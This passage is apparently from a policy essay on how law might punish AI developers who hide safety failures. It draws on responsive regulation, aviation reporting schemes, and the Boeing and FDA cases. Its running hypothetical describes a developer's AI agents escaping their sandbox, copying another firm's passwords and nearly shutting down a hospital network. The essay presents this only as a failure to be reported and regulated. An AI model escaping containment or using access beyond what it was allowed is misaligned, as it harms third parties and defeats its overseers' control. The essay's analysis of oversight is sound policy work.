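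But fines are only part of what a failure costs a company. PG&E also owed fire victims billions of dollars in compensation. A heavier penalty for deception would not cancel victims' claims or the penalties for breaking safety rules. Ostrel's honesty would make both easier to pursue, because its reports from March and June would show a court that it knew the sandbox was unsafe and left it alone.

This answer works only if the company can pay and there is a safety rule for it to break. Purdue Pharma, which fraudulently marketed opioid painkillers, faced trillions of dollars in claims when it went bankrupt, but a proposed settlement offered $7.4 billion, according to Admati and colleagues. An AI catastrophe could also cause more damage than its developer could pay for. Compensation comes after the harm, so a law that punishes deception heavily must still require developers to fix known dangers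 and penalize them more if they ignore their own reports.

The penalty for deception can also depend on how serious the hidden failure was. Hiding a hospital shutdown could carry a heavier penalty than hiding a harmless escape, and causing the shutdown could carry a heavier penalty than lying about the escape. Regulators would only need to punish lying about a failure more than reporting the same failure honestly.

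Two of the seven objections are about the size of the penalty. A bigger penalty makes it worth spending more on a cover-up, and beyond some point no company could pay it and no court would impose it. The other five are about how the law is designed. Whether developers avoid looking for problems, repeat their lies, stay silent or write defensive reports depends mainly on what the law counts as deception and whether it rewards discovery and correction. A careless but candid developer gets off lightly only where the law has no adequate penalty for carelessness.

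## What does responsive regulation recommend?

The economic models calculate how large a penalty must be if it is set in advance. Ayres and Braithwaite (1992), in *Responsive Regulation*, asked instead which response a regulator should try first, and what should make it switch to a harsher one. Ian Ayres is an American law professor and economist, and John Braithwaite is an Australian criminologist who had interviewed executives and watched inspectors in industries including medicines, coal mining and nursing homes. They advised regulators to start with persuasion, punish companies that exploit it, and forgive those that reform.

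### The enforcement pyramid

Regulators and scholars had long argued over whether companies obey the law only under threat or can be persuaded to. Braithwaite's fieldwork suggested that both sides were partly right, because the same executive could care about profit one month and about obeying the law the next. A regulator that only persuades will fail when executives put profit first, while one that mainly punishes will destroy their commitment to obeying the law, because people who think of themselves as responsible resent being treated as crooks. Punishment also uses up a regulator's resources. Ayres and Braithwaite remarked that mine inspectors who prefer to prosecute will spend more time in court than in mines.

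They cited an estimate that Chester Bowles based on his experience of American price controls in the Second World War. Bowles thought that 20% of firms would obey any rule and 5% would try to evade it. The other 75% would probably obey, but only if the threat to the dishonest 5% was credible.

The enforcement pyramid is a series of increasingly severe sanctions designed for all three groups. In Ayres and Braithwaite's example, a regulator starts with persuasion and moves on to a warning letter, a civil fine, criminal prosecution, suspension of the company's licence and finally its permanent loss. The regulator takes the next step only if the company still refuses to cooperate, and steps back down when the company changes its behaviour. The sanctions are drawn as a pyramid because most cases should end at the bottom.

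A regulator needs the middle steps. If its only power is to take a television station off the air, no station will expect it to do so over a minor breach. It also needs a severe sanction at the top, because companies have more reason to listen to polite advice from an agency that could close them down. Ayres and Braithwaite called such an agency a "benign big gun". Braithwaite and a colleague had found several in a study of 96 Australian regulators, including agencies that could stop production on oil rigs and a central bank that could take over other banks. These agencies hardly ever used their powers. The study could not show whether they achieved more than the other regulators, so it is weak evidence for the theory.

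Proponents of responsive regulation used the American workplace safety agency as their example of what to avoid. Its inspectors imposed frequent, tiny fines with no serious sanction behind them, which annoyed companies without deterring them.

### The game behind it

The case for starting gently and then retaliating comes partly from a game that the political scientist John Scholz described in 1984. A factory has to reduce its sulphur pollution. It can cooperate by finding a cheap and effective way to cut it, or it can evade the rules. The regulator can be flexible about technicalities or enforce every rule strictly. The table shows Scholz's illustrative figures for one year.

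| | Regulator is flexible | Regulator is strict |
|---|---|---|
| Company cooperates | Company pays $2m, 100 tons removed | Company pays $4m, 125 tons removed |
| Company evades | Company pays $1m, 50 tons removed | Company pays $3m, 75 tons removed |

If the company and the regulator meet only once, the company saves $1 million by evading, whatever the regulator does, and the regulator gets 25 more tons removed by being strict, whatever the company does. So the company evades and the regulator is strict, which costs the company $3 million and removes 75 tons. Both would be better off cooperating, which would cost the company $2 million and remove 100 tons. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

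Repeated meetings change the result if the regulator plays tit-for-tat, starting out flexible and then copying the company's last move. A company that evades once saves $1 million that year. When it goes back to cooperating the next year, the regulator is strict and the company pays $2 million more than it would have otherwise. On these figures, evading costs the company more than it saves on average if the chance that they meet again is above one half.

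Tit-for-tat depends on the regulator seeing what the company did. Scholz noted that a regulator playing this strategy loses out only once to a company that always evades. But a company that hides its evasion can take advantage of the regulator repeatedly. Suppose the regulator has a 10% chance of discovering the evasion each year. The company will evade for ten years on average, saving $10 million. If it then reforms, it pays an extra $2 million for one year of strictness before the regulator forgives it. To make cooperation pay, the punishment would have to cost about $10 million, five times the punishment for open evasion. Responsive regulation therefore needs a heavier response to deception for the same reason that the reporting formula does.

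### Incapacity, refusal and deceit

Ayres and Braithwaite's second reason to treat a lie differently from a mistake was that the two call for different remedies. If a company breaks a rule through incompetence, they would have the regulator persuade its managers to accept a consultant's advice. Ostrel may not know how to build a sandbox that its agents cannot escape, and it would not learn how by being fined.

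Punishing an honest mistake can also make a company dishonest. One example is a taxpayer called Smith, who misunderstands a rule and claims too large a deduction. When an auditor threatens him as a cheat, Smith's only aim is to win. If the auditor had assumed that he misread the rule, Smith would probably have apologised and paid.

The Australian legal scholar Brent Fisse used the term "reactive fault" for a company's failure to respond responsibly to a crime discovered within it. Braithwaite (2022) explains in *Maximal Accountability with Minimally Sufficient Punishment* that the test is whether the company acted in good faith and put things right. If Ostrel hides an escape and never warns the booking company whose passwords its agents copied, it fails that test, even if nobody was at fault for the escape.

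However, Ayres and Braithwaite distinguish companies that cooperate from companies that don't, which is not quite the same as distinguishing deception from failure. Ostrel would also move up the pyramid if it reported every escape truthfully but never repaired its sandbox. A regulator following their advice might send a warning after the escape in March, impose a fine after the one in June and stop the agent tests before September, when the agents would have shut down a hospital network. The pyramid handles a careless but candid developer better than a law that only adds a penalty for lying does. Ayres and Braithwaite also thought that regulators must punish even a well-meaning charitable nursing home if a financial crisis pushes its care below the legal standard.

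Responsive regulation would not impose the harshest penalties on every liar immediately. Ayres and Braithwaite wanted regulators to give cheats a second chance, and they warned against deciding too early that an offender was incorrigible. Christine Parker's *From Responsive Regulation to Ecological Compliance* (2021) quotes Braithwaite's later advice to use punishment "only reluctantly and only when dialogue fails". A developer that lied but later opened its logs would therefore move back down to milder measures. The main exception is a company the regulator will deal with only once, such as a foreign trader cheating customs, since there is no future relationship to protect. Even then, Ayres and Braithwaite thought the state could afford automatic punishment only for the most serious offences.

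Braithwaite's 1984 book on the drug industry is a test of this preference for dialogue because it dealt with serious dishonesty. He interviewed 131 executives in five countries, and much of the book was about fraud in safety testing. About thirty years later, in Corporate Crime Reporter's *Braithwaite on Corporate Crime in the Pharmaceutical Industry*, he recalled concluding that 19 of the 20 largest American drug companies had engaged in serious corruption in the 1970s.

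His fieldwork suggested that a company's own staff were often best placed to catch such fraud. One medical director suspected a scientist of running only ten of 100 required drug trials and inventing the rest. The director could quietly check how many animals had left the store and how much of the drug the scientist had used. A government inspector asking the same questions might have prompted the scientist to pour the unused drug down the sink.

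Ayres and Braithwaite built on this to propose enforced self-regulation. Each company would write its own safety rules, the government would approve or reject them, and the company's own inspectors would enforce them. If managers overruled the chief inspector, the inspector would have to tell the regulator or face prosecution. A company that kept overruling its inspectors would attract closer scrutiny, but the personal criminal penalty would be for failing to report. At Ostrel, the vice-president could still close the route and let the deadline pass, but the head of safety would risk prosecution by not telling the regulator.

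### Objections to the pyramid

Baldwin and Black (2008), in *Really responsive regulation*, contrast the theory with a government department whose inflexible use of staff and money made it harder to adjust its inspections. Such a regulator cannot easily watch a defiant company more closely. A company's conduct may also have little to do with the regulator. If Ostrel delays rebuilding its sandbox because a rival is about to launch a model, it may look defiant even though neither a friendly letter nor a stern one would have made any difference.

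Ayres and Braithwaite argued that a regulator does not need to know a company's motive, because it can appeal first to the company's sense of responsibility, then to its self-interest, and finally take away its ability to do harm. But the regulator does need to know whether the company's behaviour has changed, and a company can hide this by lying about its repairs. Braithwaite accepts that detection matters a great deal. His 2022 article says there is little evidence that punishment alone deters corporate crime, and much stronger evidence for detecting it and responding with a mix of methods. In Corporate Crime Reporter's *John Braithwaite on Corporate Crime in the Pharmaceutical Industry*, he proposed paying whistleblowers who report any corporate crime, not only fraud against the government.

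Another objection is that regulators who start with persuasion will never do anything else. As Parker reports, the criminologists Steve Tombs and David Whyte argued in 2013 that negotiating over enforcement hides a conflict between business and the public interest. Ayres and Braithwaite had foreseen part of this problem and proposed giving public interest groups the same information as the regulator, a seat at the negotiations and the right to sue. Frontier AI has groups that could play this role, but they lack these powers. The Midas Project, for example, could accuse OpenAI of breaking SB 53 but could not sue.

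Parker's earlier research on Australian cartel law identified what she called the compliance trap, in which a regulator that treats an offence as a serious wrong can lose political support if businesses and politicians don't see it that way. This is a danger in AI, where people disagree about how risky the models are. Lying to a regulator is a better candidate for severe punishment, because even people who think fears about AI are exaggerated can agree that lying is wrong. But the dispute over California's perjury clause showed that agreement on the principle may not be enough.

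The psychological evidence is also indirect. Ayres and Braithwaite relied on experiments showing that heavy-handed rewards and punishments weaken people's own motivation to behave well. Much of this research involved children and college students, who may not react as a company would. An executive deciding whether to report an escape also has to consider legal advice and shareholders.

### Frontier developers on the pyramid

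Responsive regulation relies on cooperation, which depends on companies and regulators expecting to deal with each other again. Frontier AI meets this condition unusually well because only a handful of companies train frontier models. In the Australian study, agencies were less inclined to prosecute if they regulated few companies in a single industry, regularly sent them the same inspectors and recruited many inspectors from the industry.

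The same conditions make it easier for companies to win over or corrupt their regulators. Agencies usually respond by rotating their inspectors, but that weakens the relationships on which cooperation depends. Rotation would be particularly difficult in AI if most people who understood the systems had worked for one of the developers or hoped to.

Few government staff could judge whether a developer's repairs were adequate. Ayres and Braithwaite noted that even in the nuclear industry, American inspectors checked only 1% or 2% of safety-related activities each year. California also divides the work between the Office of Emergency Services, which receives reports, and the attorney general, who brings cases. Developers may speak more freely to an office that cannot fine them, but that office cannot move up the pyramid on its own. If Ostrel falsely told the office that the sandbox was fixed,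 the response would depend on how quickly the information reached the attorney general.

AI regulation mostly lacks the severe penalties at the top of the pyramid. California, New York and Illinois do not license developers, so they have no licence to revoke. The $1 million they can fine a developer for a first violation is closer to the tiny fines that Ayres and Braithwaite criticised than to their "big gun". The FRONTIER Act would allow the government to suspend a model only if it presented an imminent catastrophic risk, so a developer that had lied about a harmless escape would not need to fear suspension.

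Regulators could fill the gap with sanctions that a company helps to carry out. The US Securities and Exchange Commission persuaded the brokerage E. F. Hutton and the oil company Gulf Oil to pay for independent lawyers, who reported publicly on the companies' wrongdoing and on which senior managers should be demoted or dismissed. Companies accept such sanctions because refusing would bring something worse. An AI regulator could require a developer that had lied to pay for outside investigators with full access to its logs, and to pause its agent tests until the investigators had reported.

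The pyramid's slow pace suits failures that a company can repeat without disaster. Some AI failures may not be like that, and it would be reckless to respond with a warning letter after an agent nearly shut down a hospital. Developers also replace their models within months, so a regulator that took a year over each step would be dealing with obsolete models. The regulator's first response should therefore depend on how dangerous the failure was, and regulators should skip the warning letter when a company lies about a dangerous failure.

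### Safe harbours and bad faith

A safe harbour is a legal promise to treat cooperative companies leniently, which is the approach at the bottom of the pyramid. Several AI proposals use the term, but two of the most prominent would protect people who examine developers rather than developers that confess.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Governor Newsom requested after vetoing the state's earlier AI bill, recommended safe harbours for outside evaluators of AI models, protection for whistleblowers and a system for reporting harmful events. It described this approach as "trust but verify". *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposed protecting good-faith safety research and auditing. Auditors would qualify only if they followed established best practice, and the protection should not leave nobody liable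 for harm.

Neither proposal would reduce Ostrel's fine if it confessed to an escape. They would affect reporting indirectly, because a hidden failure is more likely to be discovered if outsiders can test models and inspect records without fear of being sued. This may take time, since Brundage and colleagues say audits that can rule out significant deception by a developer are not yet feasible.

Wei and Heim suggested separating learning from punishment. One system would collect voluntary reports to share lessons. The US aviation regulator runs at least eight such programmes, for groups including pilots and air traffic controllers. A second system would let the public report harm, which could lead to audits. An engineer at Ostrel might then use the learning system to report the open route without exposing a colleague to punishment. But if the company could also use that system, it might file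 a report to gain protection while telling the enforcement agency that nothing had happened.

The proposal by Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, which pairs safe harbours with sanctions for misreporting, comes closest to the pyramid. Ayres and Braithwaite's only objection would probably have been to punishing every careless report, because that treats Smith as a cheat.

Braithwaite (2002), in *Rewards and Regulation*, argued that punishment is more useful than reward in regulation because companies tend to game whatever rewards they are offered. For example, an AI developer might report an escape to collect the discount without fixing the sandbox.

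The theory suggests conditions that would make this harder. A developer would earn leniency by reporting a failure before the regulator knew about it, disclosing everything it knew at the time and fixing the fault. It would lose leniency if it had knowingly lied or destroyed evidence, or if it reported the same failure again without having tried to fix it. A mistake in the first report should not count against a developer that corrects it promptly. Ostrel's engineers might report on Monday that the agents had copied one file and discover on Thursday that the agents had copied three. If the company lost leniency for correcting its report, its lawyers would put as little as possible in the next one.

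## What does aviation's record show?

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses American pilots, mechanics, airlines and aircraft designs, has for decades punished deception more harshly than mistakes. It usually forgives people who promptly report an honest mistake, and it takes away the licences of people who falsify records. This forgiveness has brought in a great many reports, but nobody has measured how much safer it has made flying.

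### Three ways to report a mistake

In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA.

The FAA set up a national reporting scheme the following April. It soon asked NASA to collect the reports, because people would speak more freely to an agency that could not punish them. FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) explains how the scheme works. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew write to NASA about anything that went wrong or nearly did. NASA stamps the strip of the form that carries the reporter's name, posts it back and keeps no copy. It then removes other identifying details and publishes what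 it learns. The FAA does not ask for the reports and may not use them to punish anyone, except in cases involving crimes or accidents.

A pilot can use the returned strip to avoid a penalty. If the FAA learns from radar that a pilot flew below the assigned altitude, it can still rule that the pilot broke the rules, but it will impose no fine or suspension if the pilot uses the strip to prove that the report to NASA was on time. The deadline is 10 days after the mistake, or after the day when the pilot learned or should have learned of it. The mistake must have been inadvertent, and the FAA must not have found the pilot in violation of its rules in the previous five years. The waiver does not cover crimes, accidents or signs of incompetence, and NASA forwards reports of crimes and accidents to the authorities with the names still attached.

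The pilot earns the waiver even if the FAA already knew about the mistake, so the scheme rewards people for informing other pilots. NASA has received about two million reports since 1976, including about 100,000 a year recently.

A second programme lets employees report to their own company. Under FAA's *Aviation Safety Action Program* (2020), a committee with one member each from management, the employees' side and the FAA reviews each report. If it accepts the report, the FAA takes no action against the employee, who may have to complete extra training. Lateness does not count against a report that is the FAA's only source of information about the event. The programme therefore gives the most protection to reports of things the FAA could not have found for itself, which is a sensible answer to the problem that Innes's model raised for AI, where a regulator would mostly hear about failures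 that were going to come out anyway.

The committee rejects reports of reckless or deliberate violations, and it treats lies even more severely. If a mechanic admits to deliberately skipping a step, the FAA can use basic facts such as the date and flight number to start its own investigation, but it generally cannot use the confession. If the mechanic admits to having signed for an inspection that nobody did, the FAA can use the whole report as evidence and pass it to the police. Only a knowing lie counts as falsification. The rule is clear, but it gives a mechanic who regrets a false signature very little reason to admit it.

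Companies have a programme of their own, with five conditions that FAA's *Voluntary Disclosure Reporting Program* (2024) sets out:

- The company tells the FAA within 24 hours of discovering the violation, and before the FAA learns of it another way.
- The violation was neither reckless nor intentional.
- It does not cast doubt on the company's competence.
- The company stopped it immediately.
- The company has a plan to prevent a repeat, acceptable to the FAA, and will later audit whether the plan worked.

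If the company meets all the conditions, the FAA takes no action and protects the disclosure from public release. In the reporting formula, the fine for a confession is then zero and the disclosure cost falls. If the company doesn't meet them, the FAA can reject the report and use all of it as evidence, so a company that is unsure whether it qualifies takes a risk by reporting. The programme does not cover defects that companies must already report by law. FAA's *Aircraft Certification Service Voluntary Disclosure Reporting Program* (2016) provides a separate scheme for manufacturers.

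### The price of a lie

Reigel (2021), an aviation lawyer, explains that the FAA regards anyone who intentionally falsifies a required record as unqualified to hold any certificate, its word for a licence. It therefore revokes all of that person's certificates, usually by emergency order. A pilot who is also a mechanic can lose both certificates over one false form, and generally has to wait a year before applying again.

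The FAA has more discretion over other violations. According to the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association, the FAA's guidance is to assign each violation one of three levels of severity and then consider how culpable the person was, from careless to intentional. The usual result is much milder than revocation. The median suspension rose from 60 to 90 days in the years before 2020, according to the Government Accountability Office's *Aviation Safety* (2020). The median civil fine was between $5,000 and $6,000.

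Until 2007, the FAA gave lighter penalties to some pilots who lied about drink- or drug-related convictions when they applied for the medical certificate they need to fly. FAA (2007) ended that policy. The law firm Shackelford objected that the regulation on medical applications allowed either suspension or revocation, while the FAA's guidance at the time allowed only revocation. Revoking everything for every lie also leaves no harsher penalty for worse lies. A pilot who omits an old conviction can lose as much as a mechanic who invents an engine inspection. Stigler described the same problem in his example of the thief.

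In 2024 the FAA proposed treating unintentional incorrect statements more like lies, by prohibiting them and allowing action against any certificate the person held. Groups representing airlines, pilots and repair shops objected that this would punish honest mistakes and discourage people from reporting safety problems, and the FAA agreed to change the proposal. The FAA's *Falsification, Reproduction, Alteration, Omission, or Incorrect Statements* (2025), in force since November 2025, lets the agency fine people who lie and take away any certificate they hold, but for an honest error it can take away only a certificate or approval that depended on the error.

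An AI law could copy this distinction. If a regulator had approved a developer's sandbox because of an honestly reported but wrong test result, it would withdraw the approval without punishing the developer. SB 53 makes the distinction less clearly.

Even the threat of losing every certificate has not made all pilots honest. In 2023 the FAA said it was investigating about 4,800 military veterans with pilot's licences who might have given incorrect or false information about their health. Many were drawing disability benefits for conditions they had not mentioned to the FAA. Some had probably misunderstood the form. But a pilot who admits to depression can lose months or years of flying, and the chance of discovery was low until investigators compared the FAA's records with veterans' benefits records. The reporting formula predicts that people will lie when disclosure does them that much harm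 and detection is that unlikely.

### Just culture in Europe

European regulators call their version of the bargain "just culture". It protects staff from punishment for honest mistakes in line with their training and experience, but not for gross negligence or deliberate violations.

An early Danish law, passed in 2001, made it an offence for air traffic controllers and pilots not to report incidents, but guaranteed them confidentiality and protected them from punishment for what they reported. Controllers filed 15 reports in the year before the change and 980 in the year after. Because Denmark introduced the protection, the confidentiality and the penalty for not reporting together, the figures cannot show which of them led controllers to report more. They show that hundreds of incidents a year had been going unreported, but not that controllers made fewer mistakes afterwards.

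The European Union's Regulation 376/2014, which has applied since November 2015, extended a similar system to all member states. Staff have 72 hours to report a serious occurrence to their employer, which then has 72 hours to tell the national authority. Governments normally may not bring proceedings over an inadvertent breach they learn of only because somebody reported it, and employers may not penalise the person who reported it. The protection does not cover wilful misconduct. It also does not cover somebody who seriously disregards an obvious risk and fails profoundly in their professional duty of care, if this causes foreseeable damage or seriously compromises safety.

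The regulation protects individuals much more than companies. A Dutch mechanic who reports a forgotten bolt can expect to keep her job, but her employer has no equivalent of the American waiver for companies that disclose. The regulation specifies in detail how people who report are protected from punishment, but it leaves each country to set its own penalties for failing to report.

National criminal law limits the protection further. In 2019 Switzerland's highest court upheld the conviction of an air traffic controller over a 2013 near miss in which nobody was hurt. Aviation regulators can promise not to punish people who report, but they cannot promise that prosecutors won't. An AI safety agency would have the same difficulty if a state attorney general could still sue a developer the agency had forgiven.

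### From penalties to persuasion

In June 2015 the FAA announced what it now calls the Compliance Program. Its inspectors would respond to most violations with counselling, training or a change in procedures if the offender was willing and able to comply. They would reserve legal action for intentional, reckless or unacceptably dangerous conduct, and for people who failed to make the corrections they had agreed to. Responsive regulation recommends much the same order of steps.

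The number of enforcement actions fell steeply. The table gives GAO's count of the actions each FAA office closed, including warning letters, fines and suspensions.

| FAA office | 2012 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Flight Standards (pilots, airlines, mechanics) | 4,998 | 881 |
| Hazardous Materials Safety | 1,788 | 578 |
| Drug Abatement (drug and alcohol testing) | 1,289 | 345 |
| National Security Programs and Incident Response | 579 | 378 |
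| Aircraft Certification (manufacturers) | 280 | 28 |
| Medical Certification | 142 | 451 |
| Airport Safety and Standards | 3 | 0 |
| Total | 9,079 | 2,661 |

Most of the fall in FAA enforcement was in warning letters and similar measures, which dropped from more than 6,000 a year to fewer than 2,000. Fines, suspensions and revocations declined only slightly. The FAA had mostly stopped writing formal letters about minor breaches, but punished serious ones about as often as before. Among the offices that cut enforcement, National Security Programs cut it least, by 35%. That office investigates intentional falsification on medical applications, so its figures fit a policy of forgiving mistakes but not lies. However, it also handles pilots who fail to report drink-driving cases.

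In a review requested by Congress, GAO found in 2020 that the FAA had not evaluated whether the programme worked across the agency and had no plans to do so. Three of its eight offices had begun to assess their own results, two intended to, and three did not intend to, one of which said it had not been told to.

GAO collected opinions instead. Officials in five of seven field offices thought that compliance had improved, and eight of 13 industry associations and other organisations called the programme effective. The people being regulated have a reason to prefer counselling to fines, though they may still be right. After one airline reported that it had repeatedly fitted incorrect parts, FAA staff traced some of the errors to an overcomplicated parts catalogue and helped the airline fix the problem. The airline reported fewer wrong parts afterwards. At another airline, a maintenance contractor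 failed to complete required inspections for 20 months while FAA inspectors kept responding with compliance actions.

The stricter approach that the FAA replaced had no better evidence behind it. In 2004, GAO found that the FAA did not evaluate its enforcement actions either, so nobody could tell whether they deterred violations.

By May 2025 the FAA had completed four years of annual assessments, and GAO closed its recommendation as implemented. The assessments measure things such as whether people correct the violations inspectors find, but they cannot show how many violations remain hidden or what would have happened if the FAA had kept sending warning letters.

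### Why safer flying is weak evidence

FAA officials told GAO that the Compliance Program had played a large part in the continuing fall in fatal accidents. That is hard to believe of the biggest airlines, which were already having almost no fatal accidents. No major US passenger airline had had one in the six years before the programme began.

The older reporting schemes have a better claim to having made flying safer, but other improvements arrived alongside them. The TWA crash that led to the reporting scheme also prompted the FAA to require large airliners to carry a device that warns pilots when they are about to hit the ground. If fewer airliners flew into mountains after 1975, the warning device and the reports from other crews could both have helped. Engines, simulators, weather radar and collision-avoidance systems also improved over the following decades, and accident rates had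 been falling since long before 1975.

Counting reports does not solve the problem, because a rise may mean that people are making more mistakes or that they are hiding fewer. Pilots also have the most reason to write to NASA when they think radar has caught them, so the reports are not a fair sample of what goes wrong. Comparing similar airlines that joined a programme at different times would be a better test, but fatal crashes are too rare for this, and counts of less serious incidents would depend partly on the reports that the programmes encourage.

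Reports also prevent accidents only if somebody acts on them. In January 2025 an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing 67 people. The National Transportation Safety Board then examined records of earlier encounters there, including voluntary reports, and found that between 2011 and 2024 at least one airliner a month had received an automatic instruction to avoid a helicopter. Crews had reported the danger and the government had the data, but the helicopter route stayed open. An AI agency that received thousands of honest reports of AI agents testing their sandboxes could also fail to act on them.

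### Southwest's missed inspections

In March 2007 Southwest Airlines told the FAA that it had missed compulsory inspections for cracks in the fuselages of 46 Boeing 737s. The aircraft had made 59,791 flights while the inspections were overdue. The FAA's disclosure programme required companies to stop a violation immediately, but according to the FAA, Southwest flew the aircraft another 1,451 times over the next nine days. When it inspected them, it found cracks in six.

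The FAA's supervising inspector had accepted Southwest's disclosure and let the aircraft fly. Two of his colleagues objected and later took the matter to Congress. In March 2008, a year after the disclosure, the FAA proposed a fine of $10.2 million, then the largest in its history. Southwest settled in 2009 for $7.5 million and agreed to pay another $7.5 million if it failed to make specified safety improvements.

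Southwest resembles the careless but candid developer more than the liar, because it had admitted the missed inspections. The FAA justified the size of the fine by citing the flights Southwest made after it knew about the problem. The FAA was right to do so, because admitting a violation should not entitle a company to continue it. Even so, the proposed fine came to about $167 for each of the 61,242 flights.

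The safe harbour had failed because an inspector would not enforce its conditions. Congress responded in 2012 by requiring the FAA to check whether a company had disclosed the same problem before, and current guidance requires a senior manager to agree before an inspector accepts a report. Inspectors can still be too patient. According to GAO's 2020 report, the Transportation Department's inspector general found that the FAA had let Southwest, the airline in the earlier case, fly aircraft that broke weight and balance rules for nearly two years.

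### What Boeing told the FAA

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed within five months, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down, and the pilots did not know how to respond. In January 2021 the US Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States. The charge concerned what two Boeing employees had told the FAA about MCAS, and prosecutors brought no charges for causing the crashes.

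Boeing admitted that its employees had misled the FAA officials who decide how much training pilots need. Those officials did not know that the company had extended its MCAS software to operate at low speeds, and they left the software out of their training report. Pilots' manuals also omitted it. The deception therefore hid a dangerous design from the regulator and also deprived pilots of information that might have saved them.

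Prosecutors agreed to drop the charge after three years if Boeing kept to certain terms. In 2024 they decided that Boeing had broken the terms, and a second agreement followed in May 2025.

| What Boeing agreed to pay | 2021 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal fine | $243.6m | a further $243.6m |
| Compensation for airlines | $1.77bn | none |
| Funds for victims' families | $500m | $444.5m |
| Spending on safety and compliance | none | $455m |
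| Total | about $2.5bn | about $1.1bn |

Only about a tenth of the 2021 total was punishment. Prosecutors set that fine equal to their estimate of what Boeing had saved by avoiding more expensive pilot training. If Boeing had thought it had an even chance of getting away with the deception, the fine would have had to be at least twice as large to deter it.

The failure itself cost Boeing much more. US regulators grounded the aircraft for 20 months, which cost Boeing more than $20 billion. Victims' families also sued, and in August 2026 a jury awarded one passenger's family $29 million, according to Law360's *Ill. Jury Awards UN Worker's Family $29M For Boeing Crash*. At that rate, compensation for all 346 deaths would total about $10 billion, some 20 times the two criminal fines combined, although most families settled privately.

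Prosecutors had less success against Mark Forkner, formerly Boeing's chief technical pilot on the 737 MAX, whom they accused of deceiving the FAA in order to defraud the airlines that bought the aircraft. Forkner's lawyers argued that Boeing's engineers had never told him how MCAS had changed and that he was a scapegoat. In March 2022 a jury acquitted him in less than two hours. The verdict does not contradict Boeing's confession, because the charges were different, but it left nobody personally punished for a deception that the company had admitted. It also shows how hard it is to prove intent to deceive when knowledge is scattered across a large company.

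The case against Boeing lasted four more years. In January 2024, two days before the first agreement was due to expire, a panel blew out of a 737 MAX in flight. That May, prosecutors told the court that Boeing had failed to set up an adequate programme to prevent fraud. Boeing agreed to plead guilty, but Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the deal in December 2024 as contrary to the public interest. The Justice Department then signed the 2025 agreement, which required no guilty plea, and asked O'Connor to dismiss the charge.

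The department argued that a trial would be risky. The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), a blog written mainly by law professors, quotes O'Connor calling this claim "unserious" because Boeing's chief executive had signed a confession to every element of the crime. O'Connor still concluded in November 2025 that he had to allow the dismissal.

Families of the victims challenged both agreements and lost in March 2026. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held in *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (2026) that their complaint about the 2021 agreement no longer mattered because Boeing's breach had ended it, and that the court had no power to review the merits of the dismissal. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *A Fifth Circuit Bait-and-Switch to Ignore Crime Victims' Rights* (2026), the families' lawyer objected that the court had called their challenge premature in 2023 and was now calling it too late. The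 court refused in May to rehear the case (Curley, 2026, *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case*), and Boeing has no conviction for the deception.

A pilot can lose every certificate for one false statement on a form. The FAA could hardly treat Boeing that way, because airlines around the world depend on its aircraft and parts, and a government might find it just as hard to shut down a leading AI developer. The FAA had let Boeing's own staff certify that each new aircraft was safe to fly, but in 2019 it took that job back for the 737 MAX, and it returned part of it only in September 2025. If an AI developer lied, a regulator could similarly require outside engineers to repeat the company's safety tests for several years before accepting its own results again.

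## What do drug and medical device cases show?

Since 1938, American food and drug law has punished a violation more heavily when the offender meant to mislead. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves new medicines and many medical devices before companies can sell them, can also stop reviewing a company's products if it no longer trusts the company's data. But companies that deceived the FDA have not reliably paid more than companies that were honest with it about bad products.

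### One year, three years, twenty years

The criminal penalties, which come right after *Injunction proceedings* in the U.S. Code, depend mainly on what the offender knew or intended. Selling a contaminated medicine or leaving out a required safety report is a misdemeanour even if nobody meant any harm. Intent to defraud or mislead makes the same violation a felony. The table also includes the general federal law against false statements, which covers lies to the FDA.

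| Offence | Maximum prison term |
|---|---|
| Violating the food and drug law, with no intent needed | 1 year |
| Violating it with intent to defraud or mislead, or after an earlier conviction | 3 years |
| Lying to the federal government | 5 years |
| Knowingly adulterating a drug so that it is reasonably likely to kill or seriously harm | 20 years |

Congress therefore treated deception as worse than an innocent failure, but much less serious than knowingly endangering people. This ranking avoids the main objection to reserving the harshest penalties for lies. It also partly addresses the problem of the careless but candid developer. If a court had already convicted Ostrel over one escape, a law like this would punish a second escape as severely as one Ostrel had meant to hide.

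The statute sets fines of only $1,000 for the misdemeanour and $10,000 for the felony. But general sentencing law now lets courts fine a company up to twice what it gained or its victims lost, so a misdemeanour can cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

Executives can commit the misdemeanour without knowing about the violation. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of John Park, president of the supermarket chain Acme Markets, after inspectors found rats in one of its warehouses. The company had 36,000 employees, and Park had left the cleaning to others. The Court held that managers are guilty if they had the authority to prevent or correct a violation and failed to, unless they were powerless to do so.

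Park paid $250, but later penalties under this doctrine have been heavier. In 2007 three executives of the company that marketed the opioid OxyContin pleaded guilty over its false claims about the drug and together paid $34.5 million, without admitting they had known of the claims. In 2016 a federal appeals court upheld three-month jail sentences for two egg producers whose eggs had given thousands of people salmonella.

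Under the Park doctrine, ignorance would be no defence for the vice-president who forbids Ostrel's staff to open the logs. But the vice-president would gain nothing under the doctrine by opening them, because the offence is complete before anyone discovers it. Prosecutors also use the doctrine sparingly, so executives may not expect to be charged under it.

Civil fines for device makers are more lenient toward honest mistakes. The FDA can seek up to $15,000 for each violation and $1 million in a single proceeding. It can seek a fine for a missing injury report only if the company departed from the rules significantly or knowingly, or put public health at risk.

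### Losing the regulator's trust

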